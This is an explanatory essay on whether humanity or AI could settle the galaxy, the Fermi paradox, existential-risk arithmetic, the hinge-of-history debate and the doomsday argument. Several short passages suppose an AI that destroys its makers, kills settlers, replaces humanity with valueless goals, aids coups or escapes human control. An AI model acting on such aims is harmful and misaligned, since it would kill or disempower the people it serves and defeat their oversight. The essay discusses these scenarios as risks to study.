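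Expansion might also be deliberately modest. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Ivliev (2026) imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1% of light speed. Each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in roughly nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would reach every star system within 100 light years. The machines would observe, store knowledge and perhaps preserve living things. They would copy themselves slowly, under strict control, and would not need a Dyson swarm.

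Ivliev argues that such probes would be so cheap and useful that some civilisation would certainly have sent them, and that we would expect to find some nearby. He infers from their absence that no civilisation within reach ever developed an automated industry in space. That would put the filter either just ahead of us or behind us. But his inference requires a thorough search of the solar system, and Vidal and colleagues point out that nobody has done one.

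Large computers would be harder to hide. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), on computers powered by stars or black holes, concludes that waste heat would be the most reliable sign of them. Its participants also discussed computers that disguise their heat as natural, and abandoned swarms that crumble into dust. A civilisation sleeping to save its resources for a colder universe would still have reason to stop the stars from wasting theirs, but the stars are still shining.

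Other civilisations might know about us and deliberately keep away, an idea called the "zoo hypothesis". Sagan and Newman suggested a version in which probes may have bypassed the solar system because intelligent life was evolving here. They also suggested that some civilisations build machines to hunt down self-copying probes, but Kipping cites later modelling in which hunters generally fail to reduce the number of probes by much. Like a ban on expansion, a zoo would need enforcing for billions of years, which is more plausible for a single early civilisation with locked-in rules than for many independent societies.

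If the zoo hypothesis is true, galaxy-wide expansion is feasible, because it has already happened. Humanity's own prospects would be worse, however, since whoever already controls the galaxy might not let us expand.

The remaining possibility is that civilisations able to settle the galaxy stay at home. Ivliev describes a 2026 proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov that societies will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see no point in settling the galaxy for prestige or romance. Michael Garrett proposes instead that AI destroys civilisations before they can spread to other planets. But such an AI might expand in its makers' place, so this explains the silence only if the AI also fails or declines to leave. Sandberg and colleagues stress that if civilisations are numerous, any such explanation must hold for almost all of them. If there have been only two or three,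 the explanation can be much less reliable, and a preference for staying at home becomes quite believable. Uneven settlement could also leave gaps that help to explain why our own neighbourhood is empty, but only if ships have short ranges.

If expansion is quiet, the empty galaxy barely lowers the probability of feasibility in the Bayesian calculation. If we would notice only one expansion in ten, even someone who was 90% sure that others arose early enough should lower that probability only from 50% to 48%. This applies to small probes and scattered outposts, but not to a civilisation that fills the galaxy with digital people and runs them on most of its starlight, because we would very probably have noticed one of those.

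## What the size of the future adds to the importance of acting now

If nobody else has claimed the galaxy, whether it ever holds a civilisation may depend on what people on Earth do. Some philosophers conclude that a few present decisions matter more than almost anything else. Their argument multiplies three quantities:

gain from an action = *V* × *q* × Δ

Here *V* is the value of a galaxy-wide future, *q* is the chance that humanity reaches it after getting safely through this century, and Δ is the amount by which the action lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe this century.

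The earlier estimate of 10³³ minds living on the galaxy's starlight gives 10⁴⁰ lives over a billion years, if each life lasts a century. With *q* at 1% and Δ at one in a million, the action is worth 10³² lives. Even if *q* were only 10⁻²⁴, the action would be worth 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people now alive. Ordinary disagreements about the inputs therefore make little difference. A critic of the argument has to show that one of the factors is extraordinarily small, that adding up lives is the wrong way to measure value, or that the lives might not be good.

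### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known version of the argument, estimates how many lives would be lost with each century that settlement is delayed. Despite these losses, Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should maximise the chance that settlement eventually happens and care much less about when.

If the galaxy stays usable for a billion years, starting to settle it a year late loses a billionth of the total value, while a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction loses a hundredth of it in expectation. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, which is about the figure Bostrom gives. Delay loses slightly more for settlers bound for other galaxies, because the expansion of space carries some of the reachable galaxies out of range each year,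 but that loss is still tiny, at roughly one part in five billion.

According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although he meant the loss from delay. Someone worried about delay would want faster technological progress, but someone worried about extinction might want some technologies to arrive later.

### If the risk never falls

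Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that a civilisation saved from today's dangers has a good chance of lasting. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to ask what happens if it doesn't. Let every century have the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of ending everything, and count a century's value only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

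*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. Now suppose that somebody removes this century's risk entirely. Humanity is sure of this century and then faces the same prospects as before, starting a century later:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

Suppose each century we survive has value *v*, and every century carries the same 20% risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then 4*v*. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, raises it to 5*v*. The gain is *v*, the value of one century, and it would be the same at any other constant level of risk. That is a great deal, but far less than the value of a galaxy-wide civilisation.

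The 20% is in line with published guesses. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of human extinction by then. People who believe such figures usually conclude that reducing existential risk should be the top priority. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that high risk weakens the case for this, because if the risk stays high, the people saved will probably not survive for long.

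Thorstad also considers the case where each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows in proportion to time (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), removing this century's risk is worth *v*/*r*, which is five centuries like ours at a 20% risk per century. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 45 such centuries. At a 1% risk, these values rise to 100 and 19,900 centuries, even though there is much less risk to remove.

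Digital people could make the growth far more abrupt. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, but from the eleventh century onwards a Dyson swarm supports 16 trillion times today's population, as estimated earlier for today's chips. If value rises in proportion to population, removing this century's risk is worth about 1.7 trillion centuries like ours. Even if the swarm had only a one in a thousand chance of being feasible, removing the risk would be worth 1.7 billion. So Thorstad's model is a strong reply to people who rely on the future being long, but a weaker one to people who expect it to become enormous soon.

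However, a society that could support trillions of people might not create them. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds that estimates of this kind can neglect how populations change. They can also ignore background risk, the other dangers a civilisation still faces after it is saved from one. The third mistake he identifies is treating the risk over the whole future as something one action can change. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, a civilisation needs an average risk below about one in two million per century. An action that raised that chance by a percentage point would therefore have to make millions of centuries safe.

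### A time of perils

The simple result changes if the present danger is temporary. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and *s* in every century after that. Removing this century's risk is then worth

*v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *vr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹(1 − *s*)/*s*

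The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, and the second is the gain from the safe period afterwards. The table gives the total for *r* = 20%, measured in centuries like ours.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% | Later risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 270 | 27,000 |
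| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The size of the future adds a lot to the importance of acting now only if the dangerous period is short and the risk then falls very far. Even a drop from 20% to 1%, which would be a huge achievement, would in the best case make this century's safety worth only 16 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than the spending removes them. People may become wiser, but not necessarily in time. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, he thinks settling other planets would do little against the most worrying dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI with harmful aims.

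The political scientist Matthew Rendall thinks Thorstad gives up on settlement too quickly. Distance makes war difficult and often pointless, as it once did between Europe and the Americas. Dangerous ideas and software can travel at the speed of light, but they need someone at the other end to receive them. Rendall expects some settlers to leave for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and to cut off contact. The future would still be large if most settlements failed but a few of these isolated ones survived.

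Rendall's reply is strongest for settlements around other stars. Within the solar system, an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could send machines to kill the settlers too, and spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, but settlers on Mars would need it to breathe.

If a tenth of the 20% risk came from dangers able to reach every settlement, spreading out would leave a risk of 2% per century. Even if the risk fell to that level after only two centuries, removing this century's risk would be worth about eight centuries like ours. Rendall's argument therefore works only if isolation also protects against nearly all the shared dangers. If vacuum decay is possible, the earlier estimates suggest that isolation could not stop it.

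The remaining route to very low risk is advanced AI. In *Existential risk pessimism*, a forum version of his argument, Thorstad (2022) criticises only arguments for a time of perils that don't appeal to AI. An institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, which would watch for threats everywhere and never change its aims, could lower the risk and keep it low. The possibility of such an institution is probably the best reason to believe in a time of perils, though the same means could let a tyrant rule for ever.

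### Betting on very small chances

Even if we live in a time of perils, somebody might object to letting a small chance of an immense prize override everything else. A 2021 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas sets out the difficulty. Someone who is certain of one good year of life is offered a trade that cuts their chance of success by a thousandth of its current value but makes the prize ten times as large. That looks like a good deal, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After about 23,000 trades, though, the chance of getting anything is one in 10 billion, and most people would rather have kept the sure year. To avoid this result, they must either refuse some trade no matter how large its prize or have preferences that run in a circle. All three options are uncomfortable, and philosophers disagree about which to accept.

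The objection applies less to societies than to individuals. A 1% chance of extinction this century would not be tiny, and governments acting together might reduce it noticeably. A single donor's chance of preventing extinction could be one in a billion. That need not be a reason to do nothing, since a voter is also very unlikely to decide an election. The objection is more serious for someone who thinks a galaxy-wide civilisation is almost certainly impossible and supports the argument only because *V* is so large. This doesn't describe Karnofsky, who calls eventual settlement reasonably likely.

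An action must also have effects that last. Suppose a reform has a 1% chance per century of being reversed. It would last 10,000 years on average, but its chance of surviving the five million years in which settlers might cross the galaxy is about 1 in 10²¹⁸. Most good deeds therefore have no predictable effect on the galactic future. Extinction is an exception because nobody would be left to reverse it, and lock-in, if it is possible, is another.

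Human extinction might not leave the galaxy empty forever. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or the expanding aliens in Hanson's model could arrive. Extinction would then change who uses the stars and when, and the loss would depend on how much better humans would have used them. Actions meant to protect the future can also do lasting harm. Surveillance built to catch terrorists might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also help a dictator stay in power indefinitely.

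### People who do not yet exist

Bostrom's total counts every happy person who never gets to live as a loss. Many people disagree, because they think making existing people happier is good but creating extra happy people is neither good nor bad. On their view, extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not be a loss for the 10⁴⁰ people who never lived.

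This neutral view is hard to state consistently. Jane might never exist in one world, have a decent life in a second, and have a wonderful life in a third. If adding Jane makes no difference to how good a world is, the second and third worlds are both as good as the first, so they should be as good as each other. But the third is plainly better than the second, since Jane is better off and nobody is worse off. Defenders can reply that worlds with and without Jane can't be ranked against each other, even as equally good. That avoids the contradiction, but it makes many ordinary comparisons impossible.

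Some people accept half of the neutral view. They see no benefit in creating a happy life, but think it wrong to create a miserable one. For them, filling the galaxy with people could do harm but almost no good, so the larger the future would be, the stronger the reason not to settle the galaxy.

Bostrom finds that speed matters much more if only existing people count. About 62 million people die each year, and advanced technology might have saved them. If it would save everyone alive when it arrived, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 16 months, compared with 10 million years if future people count too. So people who agree about the dangers of a technology could still disagree about whether to wait for it, because they disagree about whether future people count.

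The philosopher Peter Singer warned in a 2021 column against treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern. He argued that today's poverty and disease seem almost insignificant beside a galactic future, and that people could come to excuse nearly anything that makes that future more likely. He compared this to the crimes that earlier movements committed for the sake of a glorious future. The product at the start of this section does have this flaw, because it includes no limit on what anyone may do to increase Δ. Someone who accepts the calculation can add rights as a separate constraint, but that constraint has to hold even when the numbers are astronomical.

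Preventing extinction can also help people alive today. On common estimates, the best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a billion dollars saves about 200,000 people. Spending the same money to lower the chance of extinction by one in 41,000 would save as many people now alive, on average, without counting anyone in the future. It is uncertain whether a billion dollars can reduce the risk that much, but the comparison doesn't depend on anyone settling the galaxy. The size of the future matters most once the cheap precautions have been taken, or when a decision has little effect on anyone alive today.

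### Whether survival would be worth much

All of this assumes that a galaxy full of people would be good. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres argued that it would probably be a disaster. Settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, religions and politics. No common government could keep the peace over such distances, so each species would fear its neighbours and have reason to strike first. Torres used Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a state to describe the result as permanent war or dread. Torres also argued that somebody among so many worlds would run simulations full of suffering minds.

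In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) replies that Torres projects the habits of evolved animals onto beings who may have left them behind. Humans fight over territory and favour their kin because natural selection shaped them. Minds that copy themselves easily and have no genes to pass on need not do either. Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and years between neighbouring stars, comparable to the delays ancient empires coped with. They take millennia only across the galaxy, so a colony on Mars is a poor example of the danger.

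Ćirković scorns the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than the energy released by converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns. This rules out one kind of weapon, but Strumia's calculation showed that vacuum decay might need very little energy. Ćirković was too quick to dismiss the instability of the vacuum as pure speculation.

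Another of Ćirković's arguments seems to support Torres's view. Ćirković expects strange goals to die out in competition, because a machine that wanted to build spaceships would defeat one that wanted to make paperclips and would leave more descendants. This suggests that the galaxy would fill with machines that are good at building spaceships, but they would not necessarily be kind, and in Hanson's settlement race they would have little time for anything except expansion.

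Ćirković is more convincing when he says that Torres counts the suffering in future simulations but leaves out the happiness. He adds that staying on Earth would eventually mean extinction, that wild animals would go on suffering here anyway, and that the controls needed to prevent dangerous diversity in space would justify repression at home. Torres describes a plausible way for things to go wrong, and Ćirković gives reasons why it isn't inevitable, but neither has shown what the balance of happiness and suffering would be.

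MacAskill's *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025, starts from the milder worry that most futures in which humanity survives might be good but still fall far short of what was possible. He treats the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how well things go for the survivors. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survivors achieve 10% of the best feasible value. The risk of extinction then reduces the future's expected value by 2% of the best possible total (20% of 10%). Falling short reduces it by 72% (90% of the value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives). On those numbers, the second problem is 36 times as large as the first.

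One reason for a figure as low as 10% is that a rich and peaceful society could lose most of the possible value through a single moral mistake, perhaps without its citizens ever noticing. It might, for example, deny rights to digital people who can suffer, or leave almost all the stars unused when it could have filled them with good lives. The figure depends on how demanding the standard is. Someone who thinks a contented galaxy is 95% as good as the best one would put the loss from extinction at 19% and the loss from falling short at 4%, and would reasonably return to Bostrom's priority. If the average future with survivors were worse than nothing, raising the chance of survival would do harm, but improving how survivors live would still do good.

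### Decisions that could matter now

The size of the future makes a present choice more important only if the effects of that choice could last until the galaxy is settled. Preventing extinction is the clearest case, and most of the precautions are ordinary, such as better defences against engineered diseases and fewer ways for a nuclear war to start.

If an AI replaced humanity and settled the galaxy, the loss would depend on the AI's goals. A system whose goals gave no weight to anyone's experiences could use every star and create nothing of value. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore recommends work on giving AI systems good values as well as on keeping them under human control. The essay also strongly emphasises preventing AI-assisted coups, because a perfectly obedient AI would be only as good as whoever gave it orders.

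The essay also proposes rules for space, where a small early advantage could grow enormously. A country or company that seized most of the Sun's energy could dominate everyone else without using force. MacAskill suggests restricting such claims until nations agree on how to share them. The restriction might begin only when the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's, which could make it easier to accept now. New laws could also require international consent for any journey beyond the solar system, unless it was purely scientific.

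He wants such rules to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The agreements that set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, were explicitly temporary. Negotiations for a permanent version began after five years, and that version took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

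Present law leaves much about ownership in space unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies, but Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether it also stops private owners, and whether anyone may own material once it has been removed. MacAskill calls the American position very permissive towards private extraction. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) traces a long American effort to deregulate space and links it to SpaceX's dominance. Nobody drafting these rules was thinking about other stars, but the rules might still become the starting point for negotiations if settlement ever looked near. By then, though, governments could just as easily ignore a treaty that today's governments find convenient.

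### Who would own the stars

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what it thinks governments should do about AI. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the main story, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway increase in AI abilities, check each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement cover how to divide up space.

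Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared officials in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. Some buy other people's galaxies, so wealth from before superintelligence becomes permanent ownership of resources in space. The poorest are still very rich by today's standards. A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically, and universal rules forbid slavery and torture. The supplement also considers handing out claims in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

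Critics object most to the permanence of the division. Once everyone has enough comforts, people would use extra energy for computing, which would let a digital person live longer. The owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one, only because of how wealth was distributed in the decade when AI arrived. Letting people sell their claims is also risky, as Russia's privatisation in the 1990s showed. The government gave ordinary citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up in control. Expecting a final division could also do harm before it happened, by encouraging people to grab wealth quickly and oppose safety measures that might slow them down.

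One proposed remedy is to ban the sale of shares, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Another is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and leave each further shell to a later process. Allocating in stages would face the same problem as elections, because people could copy themselves before each round. The rules could count all of a person's copies as one owner, though the copies would gradually become different people.

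LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions, including property rights, through the changes that AI brings. It compares today's fears with those of Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society but wrongly concluded that it needed a completely new system. Wages rose, and political power spread more widely. The comparison is useful, but workers in Marx's time could strike, and employers and armies needed them. People whose labour nobody needs would have much less power to demand a share.

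Others think the whole discussion is unrealistic. Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, attacks the belief that shares in an AI company will buy moons and galaxies. He sees no reason why a superintelligence would hand the universe to the less intelligent species that made it. In the discussion of that piece, Alexander agrees that nobody would own anything if AI escaped human control, but he thinks an AI might instead keep following its published instructions to obey the law and serve its users. The present economic order could then carry over, partly because the people in charge would benefit from it and partly because nobody would have time to replace it. A commenter replies that new technology has often let a new elite displace the old one. *Dos Capital* argues more simply that property rights have a poor record of lasting even on Earth.

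A claim to a distant galaxy would need a guard that stayed loyal for millions of years, such as the nightwatchman AI that Forethought would place on every probe. Until someone can build one, nobody could enforce a permanent division of space. Waiting would also lose little by Bostrom's arithmetic, because a century spent deciding who should own the stars is one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. People who expect to die within that century have the most reason to object to the delay.

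## Whether to distrust the conclusion that our time is special

The case for acting now implies a flattering belief that people alive today are among the very few who can affect a galaxy's whole future. Karnofsky admits that such a belief seems more likely to come from delusions of grandeur than to be true, and says this kept him sceptical for years. He answers that every alternative is strange too.

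### Three views of the future

Karnofsky describes three views about settling the galaxy and calls all of them "wild", including his own. He thinks there is a good chance that this century will bring the technology for humans or their machines to start settling it. On what he calls the "conservative" view, settlement will happen but will take another 500 years, or even 100,000, with civilisations collapsing and recovering on the way. On the "skeptical" view, it will never happen.

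His own view is wild because it puts us at the start of the brief period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. The conservative view also puts us there, because each pixel on the chart mentioned earlier covers millions of years, so a delay of 100,000 years would not be visible.

The skeptical view is wild in a different way, because being sure that nobody will ever settle the galaxy requires being sure about the limits of technology, about what people will choose over an immense time, or about their extinction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Karnofsky adds that our period would stand out even if humanity stayed on Earth forever. The world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of history and has grown by about 2% a year only in recent centuries. If it grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would be larger than one present-day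 world economy for every atom in the galaxy. If growth eventually slows for good, we are living in the few centuries when the economy grows faster than it ever has or will.

Karnofsky also describes situations he would find ordinary, such as living in a galaxy that was already full or in a world where space travel and computers looked impossible. Instead, expansion looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty.

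His argument against the skeptical view works only against people who are nearly certain that expansion will never happen. He puts the chance of that above 50%, and someone who put it at 90% would not be claiming extraordinary knowledge.

### A special era and a special century

One weakness of the comparison between Karnofsky's view and the conservative one is that the pixel containing this century also contains the building of the pyramids and the year 60,000. If a delay of 100,000 years makes no difference on the chart, the chart gives us no reason to single out this century from the thousand in that period. If there is a 50% chance that settlement begins within 100,000 years, and each of those centuries is equally likely to be the one that decides how it goes, this century's chance is 1 in 2,000. That is far higher than the chance for a random century in the galaxy's history, but still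 low. Karnofsky accepts that the conservative view has less urgency for our generation.

Karnofsky separates two claims in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. The first is that this century could be the most important for humans, because it is their best chance to influence whatever comes after them. The second is that it could be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values become locked in before settlement starts. He thinks that if AI able to automate scientific research arrives this century, the first claim has at least a 50% chance of being true and the second at least 25%.

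The same essay points out that much the same claim could be made about other eras. The first complex animals lived in the eon that would produce humans, and people in the Scientific Revolution lived in the millennium when technology took off. Digital people might one day claim to live in the most important decade, or even the most important day. Karnofsky thinks all these claims could be true. But if decisive periods keep coming and keep getting shorter, the most decisive one may still be ahead of us.

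The case for this century in particular therefore rests on AI. In the interview, Karnofsky argues that if machines could do everything scientists and engineers do, technology that would otherwise take 100,000 years might take ten years, or one. Some evidence from 2026 points that way. In September, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions, and the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first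 general AI system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expected it in 2050 if so. Both dates fall within Karnofsky's century. However, neither forecast covers his further claim that automated research would soon lead to working probes, which would also require factories, materials and experiments.

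### How unlikely the claim is to begin with

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) takes its title from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". MacAskill measures people's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them. He then asks whether we would be among the most influential people ever to live if our civilisation went on to settle the stars.

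The answer affects what donors should do. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. Unless the present offers unusually good opportunities, someone who cares about the next billion years might do better to invest and let later people spend the proceeds.

MacAskill starts by treating himself as a random pick from everyone in the relevant group. For example, before looking at any evidence, a Scot should put the chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly that of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion are, the chance is one in 100 million.

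Evidence can overcome a low starting probability, and Bayes' rule gives the amount it takes:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. A medical trial that only just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, so 15 independent trials like it, all with the same result, would be needed to reach 11 million. MacAskill thinks the arguments about extinction and lock-in fall far short of that factor because they are informal, concern events that have not happened, and have had little scrutiny from outsiders.

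He also calls the hinge claim "fishy", meaning that it is suspicious as well as improbable. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally improbable, but most orders aren't suspicious. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if someone concludes that they live at the most important time in history, the obvious explanation is that they have made a mistake. Suppose the claim is true of one person in 100 million, but one in 100 would come to believe it through faulty reasoning. There would then be a million mistaken believers for each one who was right.

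Past cases suggest that people can easily overestimate the importance of their own time. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his neighbours because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king conquered them, but his dynasty lasted only 15 years. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, mentions the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars as times when people could have found strong reasons to think that everything depended on them. If such reasons appear misleadingly in one century in 100, having them today gives a Bayes factor of at most 100. That would raise a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

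MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in some ways. All of humanity lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone. Any person's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in a galactic civilisation, and messages can reach anyone almost at once. Technology is also changing fast, so we are more likely than most generations to come across an invention that settles the future. He considers rapid growth the best argument that our time is special. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should also think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.

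That still leaves 100 centuries, and 10% shared equally among them is 0.1% each. In the 2019 version MacAskill put his own probability at between 0.1% and 1%, while calling the range "very made-up and very unstable". If Karnofsky's condition about AI has an 80% chance of holding, his 25% for the galaxy becomes 20% overall, which is 20 to 200 times MacAskill's estimate. Their definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. Most of it comes from their different starting probabilities and how much they trust arguments about AI.

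The gap may matter less for action than it seems. MacAskill says that even a 0.1% chance might justify a lot of work on extinction and lock-in, because so much would be at stake.

### Whether the starting point is right

MacAskill's claim assumes that humanity survives and settles the stars. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this makes it a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the coming centuries were decisive because humanity might not survive them. If we knew that we were at the hinge in MacAskill's sense, we would know that extinction was not going to happen soon, so preventing it would not be urgent.

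Mogensen proposes requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be enormous. This drastically changes the starting probability. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, in the group within which we compare ourselves. If we know *N*, the chance of being in the most influential million is 1/*N*. If we don't, the chance is the average of 1/*N* over its possible values, not 1 divided by the average of *N*.

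Suppose there is a 90% chance of a trillion trillion people and a 10% chance that today's generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion, is the last. The average of *N* is about 9 × 10¹⁷, and 1 divided by that is about 10⁻¹⁸. But the average of 1/*N* is 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times as high. (MacAskill had used the average of *N* in his 2019 post, and later corrected the wording.)

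This is a good defence of Parfit, who can consistently say that we face a decisive danger, but it helps Karnofsky less. Almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which humanity dies out and nobody settles anything. If there is a galactic future, the chance that we are among its most influential million is as small as MacAskill said.

Another objection is that early times deserve more weight than late ones. Ord pointed out in reply to the 2019 post that extinction or lock-in can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. He suggested a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in *n* periods, and we know nothing else about how likely it is, its chance of happening in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so by this rule the chance of a decisive event this century is about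 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lifetimes instead of years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%.

| Starting probability | Basis | After evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | MacAskill, a trillion trillion future people | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, 100 trillion future people | 1 in a million | 11 million |
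| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill in 2019, counting centuries | 0.1% | 11,000 |
| 1 in 2,002 | Ord, counting centuries | 4.8% | 220 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting lifetimes | 84% | 2 |

In the top row, a person who sees the evidence is almost certain that the claim is false, while in the bottom row the same evidence makes them fairly confident that it is true.

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first human would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of them must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones. This restriction seems right, because extinction or lock-in might never happen, so their probabilities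 over time don't have to add up to 1.

MacAskill's complaint about starting dates is harder to answer. Laplace's rule gives 22% for this century if we count from the Industrial Revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, but about 1 in 2 million if we count from the first mammals. The rule doesn't specify which date to use. MacAskill also noted that he and Ord were discussing different claims, since a century can contain a decisive event that nobody can influence. Still, he agreed that earlier generations deserve some extra weight. If we are unsure which rule to use, we should take a weighted average of their results, and even a modest weight on Ord's rule puts that average well above the top rows of the table.

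### Whether influence is still rising

MacAskill also argues that an educated European in 1600 would have done more good by passing money on to us than by trying to improve the distant future directly. Such a person believed that witches could raise storms and had never heard of most of the dangers to humanity's survival. Our knowledge and moral views are probably still poor by the standards of later centuries, so we too may do more good by passing money on to our descendants.

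Mogensen doubts that the comparison supports saving. The choice is between spending and investing, so the relevant difference is between the good each would do at a given time. Suppose a sum would have done one unit of good in 1600 whether spent or invested, and would do ten units today either way. The good that spending can do has risen tenfold, but nobody at either date has a reason to prefer investing. Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as an investment, yet treats founding a lasting religion as a possible form of direct influence. If every action aimed at the distant future counted as an investment, people who care mostly about that future would only ever invest.

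### The doomsday argument

If humanity has a galactic future, we are certainly early in it, though we may doubt our influence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie built the doomsday argument on that fact. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, illustrates it with about 60 billion people born so far and two possible totals, 200 billion if humanity dies out soon and 200 trillion if it lasts much longer.

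If your place in the order of births is like a random draw, the chance of drawing any particular place is 1 in 200 billion for the short future and 1 in 200 trillion for the long one. Your actual place is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the future is short. Someone who initially thought the two futures equally likely should now be 99.9% sure of the short one.

The chance of a galactic future falls much further. The earlier estimate of 10⁴⁰ lives is 5 × 10²⁸ times the total of 200 billion. If the odds started even, the chance of such a future would fall to about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸, whatever engineers could show about probes.

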